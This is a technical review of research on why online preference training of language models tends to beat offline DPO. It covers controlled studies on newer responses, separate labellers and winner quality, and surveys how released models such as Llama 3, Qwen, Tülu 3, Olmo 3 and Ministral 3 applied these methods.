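In many comparisons, including Guo and colleagues', the online method uses a judge that the offline method doesn't have. But the online method usually wins even when both start from the same preference pairs. In that setup, the offline method trains the policy directly on the pairs, while the online method uses them to train a reward or preference model, which then labels the policy's new responses. This result is more puzzling because those labels can't contain any information about people's preferences that wasn't in the original pairs.

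The ablations of 2017 and 2019 don't bear on this puzzle, because their online versions kept receiving new judgments from outside.

### A gap at equal KL divergence

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training, using IPO's squared loss for both and changing only where the responses came from. Offline training used responses from a stored dataset, while online training sampled them from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model trained on that same dataset.

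The team plotted win rates against KL divergence for checkpoints throughout training because, with overoptimisation, comparing two final models could just show which one stopped at a better point. A separate "golden" preference model judged each checkpoint against a fixed baseline. The four tasks used OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chat Arena.

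Both methods overoptimised, but at the same KL divergence the online policies generally won more often, and their best checkpoints beat the best offline ones on all four tasks. The gap was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. The researchers tried many training settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the gap. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence leaves out the extra compute the online method needs to generate responses and train a preference model.

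The team then tested five explanations for the gap. Two concerned the data, namely that the online method saw a wider range of responses and that the stored responses were too poor. Neither explained the gap convincingly. Rosset and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a wider range of responses is not the reason, since pooling every round's pairs gave a lower AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Offline training did improve when it used responses similar to those of the starting policy, which imitates the first stage of an online run.

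The results did not support a third explanation, that offline policies are poor at telling good responses from bad ones. Offline policies were better at this than online policies but worse at writing responses, and the two abilities were hardly correlated. This fits DPO-style losses, which depend only on the gap between the winning and losing responses.

The gap also persisted with larger policies and with a loss closer to ordinary supervised training. The study used no state-of-the-art models and did not test PPO, whose loss is hard to apply to stored data.

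### PPO against DPO, and where the good responses are

In 2024, Shusheng Xu, Fu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Carefully tuned PPO did better on every task they tested, from dialogue to competitive programming. DPO did worse when the stored responses were unlike those of its starting model. Fine-tuning the starting model on responses similar to the stored ones before DPO reduced the problem, as did iterated DPO with a reward model as the labeller, but DPO still did not overtake PPO.

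*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) varied the components of preference training one at a time. Better preference data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains. Larger reward models improved maths by up to 5% but made little difference elsewhere. A developer choosing between a better dataset and a better algorithm should therefore probably start with the dataset.

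These two studies can't show what causes the online advantage, because PPO differs from offline DPO in the responses it trains on, its use of a separate reward model, and its loss.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when on-policy samples matter. In some of their tests, the reward depended only on a response's length. On-policy sampling helped a lot when the highest reward went to very short responses, which the starting policy rarely wrote, but made little difference when the highest reward went to responses of typical length. Response C in the earlier three-response example is an instance of the first case.

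After these studies, four explanations for the online advantage were still plausible: newer responses, a separate labeller, more labels, and better winning responses. A typical round of iterated DPO involves all four.

The number of labels is the easiest factor to rule out as the sole cause, because iterated DPO still performed better when Xiong et al. and Pang et al. kept the amount of data roughly equal.

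### Newer responses, same labeller

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to isolating the effect of newer responses. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the training responses. They updated it after every step in the online version, every 5, 10 or 100 steps in the versions they call semi-online, and never in the offline version. Even the offline version therefore trained on the starting model's own responses, and the same judge labelled the responses in every version.

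They also compared these versions with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. Instead of using a value model, GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one with the group's average:

A(y) = r(y) − average reward of the group

Suppose the policy generates eight solutions to a maths problem and two are correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in a solution is assigned that solution's advantage, and a PPO-style update makes the tokens more or less likely accordingly. If all eight solutions are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

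For maths, a program checked the final answers, and each DPO pair combined a random correct solution with a random wrong one. For open-ended requests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst responses. The table gives accuracy on two maths tests, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Steps between updates of the sampling model | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
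|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement on each test. In maths, updating the sampling model every 100 steps was enough to match online DPO, which agrees with Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that online DPO still works with old samples. GRPO and online DPO performed about equally well in maths, and each did better on one of the open-ended benchmarks. The choice of loss seems to matter less here than whether the responses come from a recent version of the policy.

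On open-ended requests, however, training was too unstable when the sampling model was updated once every 100 steps. This task used only 1,000 prompts, so 32 steps covered all of them, and 100 steps went through them about three times with the same sampling model.

In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues replaced the reference policy whenever they updated the sampling model. Some of the benefit could therefore come from a weaker KL penalty, as with the resets in iterated DPO. But when they kept the reference fixed in online maths training, responses sometimes became extremely short and the reward fell.

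The team also tried an extra loss term that makes the winning solution more likely. This term had helped Pang and colleagues, but it brought no benefit in these runs. The winning solutions' probabilities were not falling much, so there was little for the term to correct.

### Rounds of DPO against reinforcement learning

If training can use somewhat old samples, a few large rounds of DPO might do as well as reinforcement learning. Tu, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (2025), using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. They ran six rounds on about 8,000 maths problems, pairing correct solutions with wrong ones. Progress had nearly stopped after three rounds, so they raised the sampling temperature in the later ones to get more varied solutions.

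Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Two models trained from the same starting point by reinforcement learning, SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, scored 48.8% and 47.7%. These differences are too small to rank the methods. One benchmark, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so solving one more of them raises the average by about 0.7 points. The researchers also took SimpleRL-Zero's scores from its own report instead of running the model themselves.

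The difference in compute is clearer. The six rounds took about a day on four A800 GPUs, whereas SimpleRL-Zero used 32 faster H100 GPUs for a day and a half.

How much DPO helps depends heavily on the starting model. In a separate test, a single round raised the average score of the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 56.7% to as much as 64.0%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, after some supervised fine-tuning, rose only from 25.4% to 26.5%. Lanchantin and colleagues got large gains from the Instruct version with online DPO and many more problems, so the small gain does not reflect a weakness of Llama models in general. Qwen2.5-Math already used self-checking phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate" before DPO, and Tu and colleagues concluded that DPO had strengthened existing habits instead of creating new ones.

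In another experiment they also updated the labeller, a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. After each round, the language model DeepSeek-V3 annotated the policy's latest solutions, and they retrained the reward model on those annotations. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model's average rose to 62.7%, 64.0% and 65.8% over three rounds. There was no comparison run with a frozen reward model, so it's unclear how much the retraining contributed.

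The study shows that iterated DPO can match reinforcement learning at this scale. It gives less evidence about why, because every method in the main comparison trained on new responses. Tu and colleagues expect DPO to explore too little for long, large-scale training runs.

### Why a separate labeller might help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, online reinforcement learning and offline training reach the same policy when they start from the same dataset. One condition is that reward models and policies can express the same preferences.

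Their preferred explanation for the online advantage is that recognising a good response is often easier than writing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from limited comparisons. Reinforcement learning searches only for policies that do well by that rule, whereas offline training has to choose among all the policies that fit the data. For example, a few hundred comparisons might be enough to learn that a summary should mention the main event, but not how to write such a summary for any article.

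They tested this on Reddit summaries by making it about as hard to judge a summary as to write one. In one version, the summaries were only two words long, so writing one was hardly harder than judging it. In the other, the reward was the overlap with a human-written reference summary, which is hard to predict without knowing how to write that summary. The online advantage disappeared in both versions. If newer responses were always useful in themselves, they should have helped here too.

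### Testing the labeller directly

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) make a related argument in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* and test it more directly. They say that earlier work, including the Google DeepMind study and Tajwar and colleagues' paper, overlooked the quality of the reward model. They think the online advantage probably comes partly from on-policy data and partly from the separate preference model that iterated DPO uses.

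The experiments used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on prompts from Anthropic's dialogues. A larger gold reward model labelled the original pairs and evaluated the results. Iterated DPO also used a preference model of the same size as the policy, trained from the same supervised model on the same pairs. This preference model picked the best and worst of eight new responses to each prompt. Each of the three rounds used a third of the prompts, so iterated DPO used no more prompts or gold labels than offline DPO.

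The crucial test repeated these rounds without the separate preference model, using DPO's implicit reward to label the new responses instead. With the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, this lowered the final win rate from 72.7% to 66.8%. Offline DPO scored 63.3%. (These figures average the win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses.)

The team also wanted to know whether a preference model could help without any new responses. Their method, DP3O, trains the policy on the stored pairs but replaces DPO's certain labels with a mixture:

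target = α + (1 − α) × p

Here p is the preference model's probability that the recorded winner is better, and α sets how much weight the original label keeps. If p is 80% and α is 0.5, the DPO target is a predicted probability of 90% instead of 100%. The policy therefore learns less from a pair when p is close to 50%. This version reached 68.0% in 42% less time than iterated DPO.

Putting the results together gives a two-by-two comparison:

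| Responses | No separate preference model | Separate preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| New responses in each round | 66.8% | 72.7%, or 74.3% with DP3O's targets |

Compared with offline DPO, new responses alone gained 3.5 points, the preference model alone gained 4.7, and the two together gained between 9 and 11. These results support the claim that the labeller matters, but newer responses also helped substantially.

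Why would a separate model be the better judge, when it has learned from the same pairs? The theoretical part of the answer is a bound on a preference model's average error:

error ≤ 2 × log(|F| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of comparisons, |F| is the number of different preference functions the model could represent, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Picking out the right function takes more comparisons when there are more possible functions. With δ = 5%, going from a million possible functions to a trillion requires about 80% more comparisons for the same guarantee.

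Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO's implicit reward can represent many more functions than a separate preference model can. In the smaller Pythia model, the preference model's final layer has about 2,000 weights, while DPO's final layer, which predicts the next token, has about 103 million. When they trained both kinds of model on randomly assigned labels, DPO memorised the labels almost perfectly, whereas the separate model did no better than guessing. This shows how easily DPO can fit noise, but it is weaker evidence about what each model can represent, because both have a large trainable network below the final layer and they trained for only three passes through the data.

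Another concern is that the models may have been trained at different learning rates. According to the main text, all the models in the controlled experiments had the same rate, but the appendix gives the preference model a rate ten times the policy's. The preference model may therefore have been a better judge partly because it learned more from its single pass through the data.

Using a separate labeller can also make results worse. The researchers repeated the experiment after flipping some of the original labels. With 30% flipped, iterated DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, the labels carried little information, and offline DPO fell to 37.6%. Iterated DPO scored 19.3% after the first round, 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third, as each round trained the policy further towards the preference model's mistakes. DP3O did best at both noise levels,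 presumably because its targets reflect the preference model's uncertainty.

### Better winning responses

New responses might help simply because the preferred responses get better. As a policy improves, the best of its eight samples improves too, and the next round trains on that sample. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately. They collected five responses to each of about 42,000 prompts, ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model on different combinations.

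Training on pairs with the best response as the winner and the worst as the loser gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Changing only the loser, to the second-best response, lowered the win rate to 33.6%, while changing only the winner, to the second-worst response, lowered it to 25.8%. A smaller dataset gave the same pattern. The score gap between winner and loser also mattered little by itself. Keeping the same winners and roughly halving the average gap lowered the win rate only from 33.0% to 31.6%.

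They explain this with a formula for the policy that minimises DPO's loss:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of winners and losers, which they assume to be independent. If β = 1 and the losers come from the reference policy, the trained policy matches the distribution of winners exactly. Pan and colleagues take this to mean that the winners' quality limits what DPO can achieve. With the smaller values of β common in practice, however, the limit is looser. At β = 0.1, a response twice as common among winners as among losers has its probability multiplied by about 1,000 before rescaling, so the policy can concentrate on the best of the winners.

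Their results are also consistent with a separate benefit from on-policy data. When 10% of the data was on-policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, although the winners' average score stayed the same. With poorer winners, the same change raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%, so on-policy data seems to help more when the winners are good.

This does not contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that poor stored responses do not explain the online advantage. Better winning responses can greatly improve offline training without making it as good as online training.

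According to one of the paper's theorems, online DPO is approximately the same as supervised fine-tuning on the winners when the winners are fixed in advance, for instance because a stronger model wrote them, and only the losers come from the current policy. When β is small, every pair gets nearly the same weight, so the update pushes down random samples from the policy. This has no effect on average, because lowering all of a policy's responses in proportion to how often it writes them changes nothing. The remaining effect is the push towards the winners, as in supervised fine-tuning.

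In experiments on the larger dataset, this version scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the winners. In ordinary online DPO, the winners improve as the policy that generates them improves, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### An online run that lost to an offline one

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report a case where online DPO did worse. They wanted to improve multilingual models without collecting preferences in each language. In their main method, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM and scored them with a reward model trained on English preferences. They paired the highest-scoring response, as the winner, with a clearly below-average one, as the loser, and then trained on these pairs with offline DPO.

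An appendix compares offline and online DPO on Danish tasks. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model, and its scores varied more. The researchers attribute the difference to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases and each new batch of responses gives it more chances to do so. Offline training uses the reward model only once, on responses from the starting policy.

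That could well have happened, but the experiment doesn't establish it. To save computation, the online version sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, so its winners were probably worse relative to what the policy could write. According to Pan and colleagues, that alone could reduce the gain. The Copenhagen team also cite the theorem about fixed winners in support, although their online policy wrote its own winners. An outside reward model isn't enough by itself to make online DPO fail, because Lanchantin and colleagues used one successfully. The Copenhagen team call their result suggestive, since it covers one language and one online method.

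The same paper offers some evidence that on-policy data helps. Averaged over seven languages, multilingual DPO improved scores by 0.4 points when the team trained EuroLLM on its own responses, and by about 0.2 points when they used responses from aya, a 3-billion-parameter model. They attribute the difference to on-policy sampling rather than data quality. But aya is smaller than EuroLLM and its responses got lower reward scores, so data quality could also explain the difference.

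It also tested whether training on the winners alone is enough. Supervised fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring responses left EuroLLM's average score roughly unchanged and lowered aya's by more than seven points. DPO on the same winners along with losers slightly improved both. This suggests that the losers are useful, but the fine-tuning runs used a learning rate 40 times as high as DPO's, which could account for much of the damage.

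### Judges, length and model size

Online DPO can raise a model's win rate while making it worse at other tasks. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on open-ended requests, online DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 27% to 83% but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained on both open-ended requests and math problems, MATH-500 accuracy rose to 57.3% and the Arena-Hard score rose from 27.8 to 57.1.

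Length makes the open-ended results harder to interpret. Responses generally grew longer in the online and semi-online runs because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The team chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward and used a benchmark that also adjusts for length. But a judge and the reward model may both give higher scores for other features, such as headings or confident phrasing, and online training gives the policy more chances to learn to produce them.

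As in the earlier synthetic tests, Zhang and colleagues used a gold reward model that did not reproduce human labellers' mistakes, and its labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula that the preference model assumed. Their results with flipped labels show that the ranking of methods can reverse when the labels are bad enough. Human errors are also less random than flipped labels, so a preference model might learn them as if they were real preferences.

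Most of the policies in these experiments had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline training persisted with larger policies, but nobody in these studies repeated the tests of the labeller or the winners on a much larger model. A larger policy might judge its own responses better, which would reduce the advantage of a separate preference model.

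The maths experiments avoid the problems with judges and length because a program checks the answers. Newer responses still improved accuracy by about five points on MATH-500 and three on NuminaMath. This is the strongest evidence that newer responses themselves help, but it comes from tasks where the labeller almost never makes a mistake.

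## How released models have used these procedures

Technical reports on released models describe much larger training runs than these experiments. Developers rarely changed one thing at a time in those runs, so the reports are better evidence of what developers did than of why it worked. The reports cover most of the same four questions: who wrote the responses, who labelled them, how many rounds there were, and whether the reward model changed. Developers of closed models publish too little about their post-training (everything after pretraining) to answer these questions.

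### Six rounds of human labels for Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 3, with up to 405 billion parameters, in six rounds of post-training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each round had four main steps:

1. Annotators compared responses to each prompt from two different recent models and rated how strongly they preferred one. Sometimes they also edited the better response to improve it further.
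2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The latest chat model wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these responses and other examples.
4. DPO trained the resulting model, mostly on the latest human comparisons.

This is iterated DPO with people as the main judges. Meta updated the reward model every round, but used it to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, not to label pairs for DPO. The pairs stayed fixed within a round and came from the previous rounds' best models, so they were close to on-policy, but not strictly on-policy. Both the reward model and DPO used only pairs in which annotators saw a clear difference. As the models improved, Meta gave the annotators harder prompts.

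Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey checkable instructions such as a word limit. The report gives no figures for this finding, so it's hard to compare with the experiments in which well-tuned PPO did better.

Meta had to change DPO in two ways to make it work reliably at this scale. It added Pang and colleagues' loss term for the winning response, with a weight of 0.2 instead of 1. It also left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the winner and the loser, so the loss would otherwise push their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected that this conflict made some models repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly.

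New samples alone did not always help. When Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on its own answers to programming problems, performance did not improve and sometimes fell. The team then ran the code against tests and let the model revise its failed solutions, keeping only dialogues that ended with a passing solution. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but became correct after revision.

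### Qwen's offline and online stages

Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes DPO in two stages. The offline stage used a stored dataset that included human rankings of responses from Qwen models of several sizes, and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. In the online stage, the current policy wrote several responses to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. This happened "in each episode", but the report doesn't give the length or number of episodes, so the second stage could be online or iterated DPO. The report also doesn't mention retraining the reward model.

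Five months later, Alibaba kept the two stages but replaced DPO with GRPO in the second. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes about 150,000 pairs for the offline stage, made from the supervised model's own responses to new prompts. Responses that passed quality checks, such as executing the code or comparing the answer with a known one, became winners, and those that failed became losers. People also reviewed the data before DPO made one pass through it.

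The online stage used a reward model to score responses for qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness. The policy generated eight responses per prompt. Each episode contained 2,048 responses, the same as a training batch, which suggests one update per episode and therefore almost strictly on-policy training. Training began with prompts whose responses received widely varying scores. This makes sense for GRPO because a group of responses with identical scores provides no training signal.

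Alibaba trained the reward model on responses from Qwen checkpoints at various stages of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The training data therefore included responses from policies somewhat like the one whose responses it would score. This reduces the problem of the reward model going out of date, even if Alibaba didn't retrain it during the run.

The team put maths and coding in the offline stage because reward models judged them poorly. Later developers mostly trained them online instead. Maths and coding became the easiest tasks to train online once developers used a program to give the reward directly.

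### A small share of on-policy pairs in Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released its data and code. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes one round of DPO on a large synthetic dataset. For each prompt, four models from a varied pool wrote responses, and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating became the winner, and a random lower-rated one became the loser.

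For some prompts, one response came from Tülu's own supervised model and the other from a different model. The team calls these pairs on-policy, although Guo and colleagues would require both responses to come from the current policy. The set labelled on-policy has 19,444 pairs, about 7% of the 271,409 used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

To test the value of Tülu's own responses, the team used the same prompts to build three datasets: one with no Tülu responses, one with a Tülu response in every pair, and a mixture. Including Tülu's responses improved the average benchmark score over using only other models' responses. GPT-4o labelled all three datasets, so the labeller can't explain the difference. But all the responses were generated before DPO training began, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of generating new ones as the policy changes.

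The choice of labeller mattered less than it had for Guo and colleagues. When five language models labelled the same 10,000 prompts and responses, the average score after DPO ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. All five were strong models, whereas Guo and colleagues had included a labeller as small as the policy. Extra pairs for the same prompts didn't help much. Recombining the responses to 64,000 prompts into 383,000 pairs gave about the same average as the original 64,000 pairs.

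Ordinary DPO slightly lowered the average score in an early test, from 55.7 to 55.2. A length-normalised version raised it to 57.3. It divides β by the number of tokens in each response:

−log sigmoid((β / length of winner) × log(π(winner | x) / π_ref(winner | x)) − (β / length of loser) × log(π(loser | x) / π_ref(loser | x)))

With the team's β of 5, the effective β is 0.05 for a 100-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token one. Dividing by length removes the advantage that longer responses have in ordinary DPO, where the same small change in every token's log-probability adds up to five times as much over 500 tokens as over 100.

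The team also trained a reward model on a DPO dataset and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one, or about 14 times the machine time. The team had not tuned the reward model and thought more tuning might improve PPO.

The final recipe still used PPO, but with a different source of reward. After DPO, the team used what they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gave a response 10 points if its answer was correct or it obeyed the stated constraints, and zero otherwise. Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were maths problems, and half were instructions with checkable constraints. The policy generated new responses throughout this stage, and the program couldn't become less accurate as the policy changed.

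### DPO before reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

The institute's next recipe made DPO even more off-policy. The institute trained its Olmo 3 Think models, which write out long chains of reasoning, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For each DPO pair, *Olmo 3* (2025) used a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the winner and one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version as the loser. Neither response came from Olmo, and nobody judged the pair. The recipe treated the larger model's response as better, which was usually a safe assumption because the two models averaged 83.2 and 35.1 on ten benchmarks.

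The improvement depended on including the losers. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The team concluded that the model had little left to gain from imitating Qwen3 but could still learn from how the winners and losers differed. Pan and colleagues had found that the winners' quality mattered more than the gap between winner and loser. The two results are compatible because the Olmo comparison kept the same winners and didn't test better ones.

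In another test, the team varied which stages the 7-billion-parameter model went through after supervised fine-tuning:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 |
| With DPO | 72.7 |
| With reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| With DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

These are single evaluation runs, but they suggest that the model learns partly different things in the two stages. The DPO model was also more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. This matters for reinforcement learning, which can only reward a correct solution if the policy generates one.

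The reinforcement learning stage used a modified GRPO on about 100,000 prompts. Programs checked maths, code and precise instructions, and a fixed language model scored general chat. The team dropped the KL penalty, so this stage had no reference policy, and reported that this did not lead to overoptimisation. But when they trained only on checkable instructions, scores on that task rose while AlpacaEval 2 scores fell. Mixing in other tasks, including chat, prevented the drop.

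Even with the mixture, reinforcement learning often undid part of DPO's improvement in chat. The table follows four Olmo models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. It shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on AIME 2025, a maths competition:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Think, 7 billion parameters | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 |
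| Think, 32 billion | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 |
| Instruct, 7 billion | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 |
| Instruct, 32 billion (version 3.1) | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |

When the team extended the larger Think model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps, its AIME score rose to 78.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell back to 69.1, the same as before DPO.

Generating responses took most of the compute. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated responses and 8 trained the policy, yet the training machines were still idle three quarters of the time. The team adopted Noukhovitch and colleagues' asynchronous approach and updated the generating models without waiting for unfinished responses, so a response could begin under one version of the policy and end under another. The change roughly doubled generation speed without a measured loss of accuracy.

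### Online DPO and its replacements in 2026

Online DPO was still in use in 2026. Mistral used it for every instruction-following and reasoning model in its open-weight Ministral 3 series, which has 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. As Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, describe it, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a separate language model estimates the probability p that the first is better. Training uses both possible labels, weighted by that probability. If h is how far training has raised the first response relative to the second, the loss has the form

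−p × log sigmoid(βh) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−βh)

As with DP3O's targets, the policy learns less from close comparisons than it would under DPO, which treats every preference label as certain. Mistral also calibrated the judge's probabilities because the method depends on them.

The team reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO, partly because it can correct the model's own faults. For example, small models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and the training code automatically marks any such response as the loser. Stored pairs from other models might never contain this fault.

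Mistral trained its Ministral reasoning models with GRPO, first rewarding correct answers and then rewarding answers that a language model judged to meet written criteria. Finally, it used online DPO to improve conversation, which this reinforcement learning had not addressed, and gave the judge only the final answers, without the reasoning. Online DPO considerably improved the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on chat benchmarks. The smallest model improved little on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations. Olmo 3 instead used DPO before reinforcement learning, to prepare for it.

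Three other 2026 recipes did not use DPO. The code-focused Mellum 2 went straight from supervised fine-tuning to a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check every training prompt, so the developers didn't need a reward model, whose errors might dominate training.

The other two recipes ended with on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes the responses and a teacher model evaluates them. In its usual form, training minimises the average of

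log(π(y | x) / π_teacher(y | x))

over the student's own responses y. This is the KL penalty with the teacher in place of the reference policy. The teacher gives a signal for every token, unlike GRPO's single score for a whole response.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialists in areas such as coding and office work, then combining them into one model through this kind of distillation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with two teachers, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment, each trained by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues see such distillation as a way to preserve behaviour learned in separate stages, not only to make models smaller.

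Of the nine recipes in the table, three used DPO on pairs that developers renewed during post-training, three used one offline DPO stage before reinforcement learning, and three had no DPO stage.

| Model | Use of DPO | Whose responses? | Whose labels? | Rounds | Reward model renewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Iterated | Recent versions of the model | Mostly people | Six | Yes, each round |
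| Qwen2 (2024) | Offline, then online or iterated | Stored, then current policy | People and automatic checks, then a reward model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | Offline, then GRPO | Supervised model, then current policy | Checks and human review, then a reward model | One DPO stage | Not stated |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Offline, then PPO | Mostly other models, then current policy | GPT-4o, then programs | One DPO stage | None used for labels |
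| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Offline, then GRPO variant | Two Qwen3 models, then current policy | None, then programs and a language model | One DPO stage | None used |
| Ministral 3 (2026) | Online, after GRPO in reasoning models | Current policy | A pairwise reward model | Continuous | Not stated |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | None; GRPO variant | Current policy | Programs | One run per version | None used |
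| Solar Open 2 (2026) | None; reinforcement learning and distillation | Current policy | Checks, then twelve teachers | One distillation stage | Not stated |
| Beam (2026) | None; reinforcement learning and distillation | Current policy | Task rewards, then two teachers | One distillation stage | Not stated |

Four reports from 2026 are too few to show how common online DPO still is, but in several of their recipes, developers have dropped DPO but still train the model on its own new responses. The larger change is that labels now come less often from a model of human preferences and more often from a program or a specialised teacher model.

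### Offline DPO when every sample costs money

New responses cost more when the model has to use outside services to produce them. A deep research agent, for example, answers a difficult question by searching the web many times and reading what it finds. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of training such an agent with GRPO. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, and fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees. The paper estimates that two published agents cost more than $2,900 and $4,300 to train.

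The OffSeeker agent starts from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and uses only offline training. Training began with fine-tuning on 33,000 research sessions recorded from stronger models. The fine-tuned model then attempted new tasks several times, and a language model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts at each task with the two worst gave about 21,000 pairs for a single round of DPO. DPO therefore used the fine-tuned model's own responses, but no new ones were generated as the model changed.

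The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer, an agent of the same size that had online reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

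Each agent scores higher than the other on three benchmarks. DPO added only about two points on average, so most of OffSeeker's performance comes from Qwen3 and the recorded sessions. Zhou and colleagues report zero search fees during training, but this excludes the searches needed to record the sessions and generate the DPO pairs. Those are one-time costs, though, and other researchers can reuse the data.

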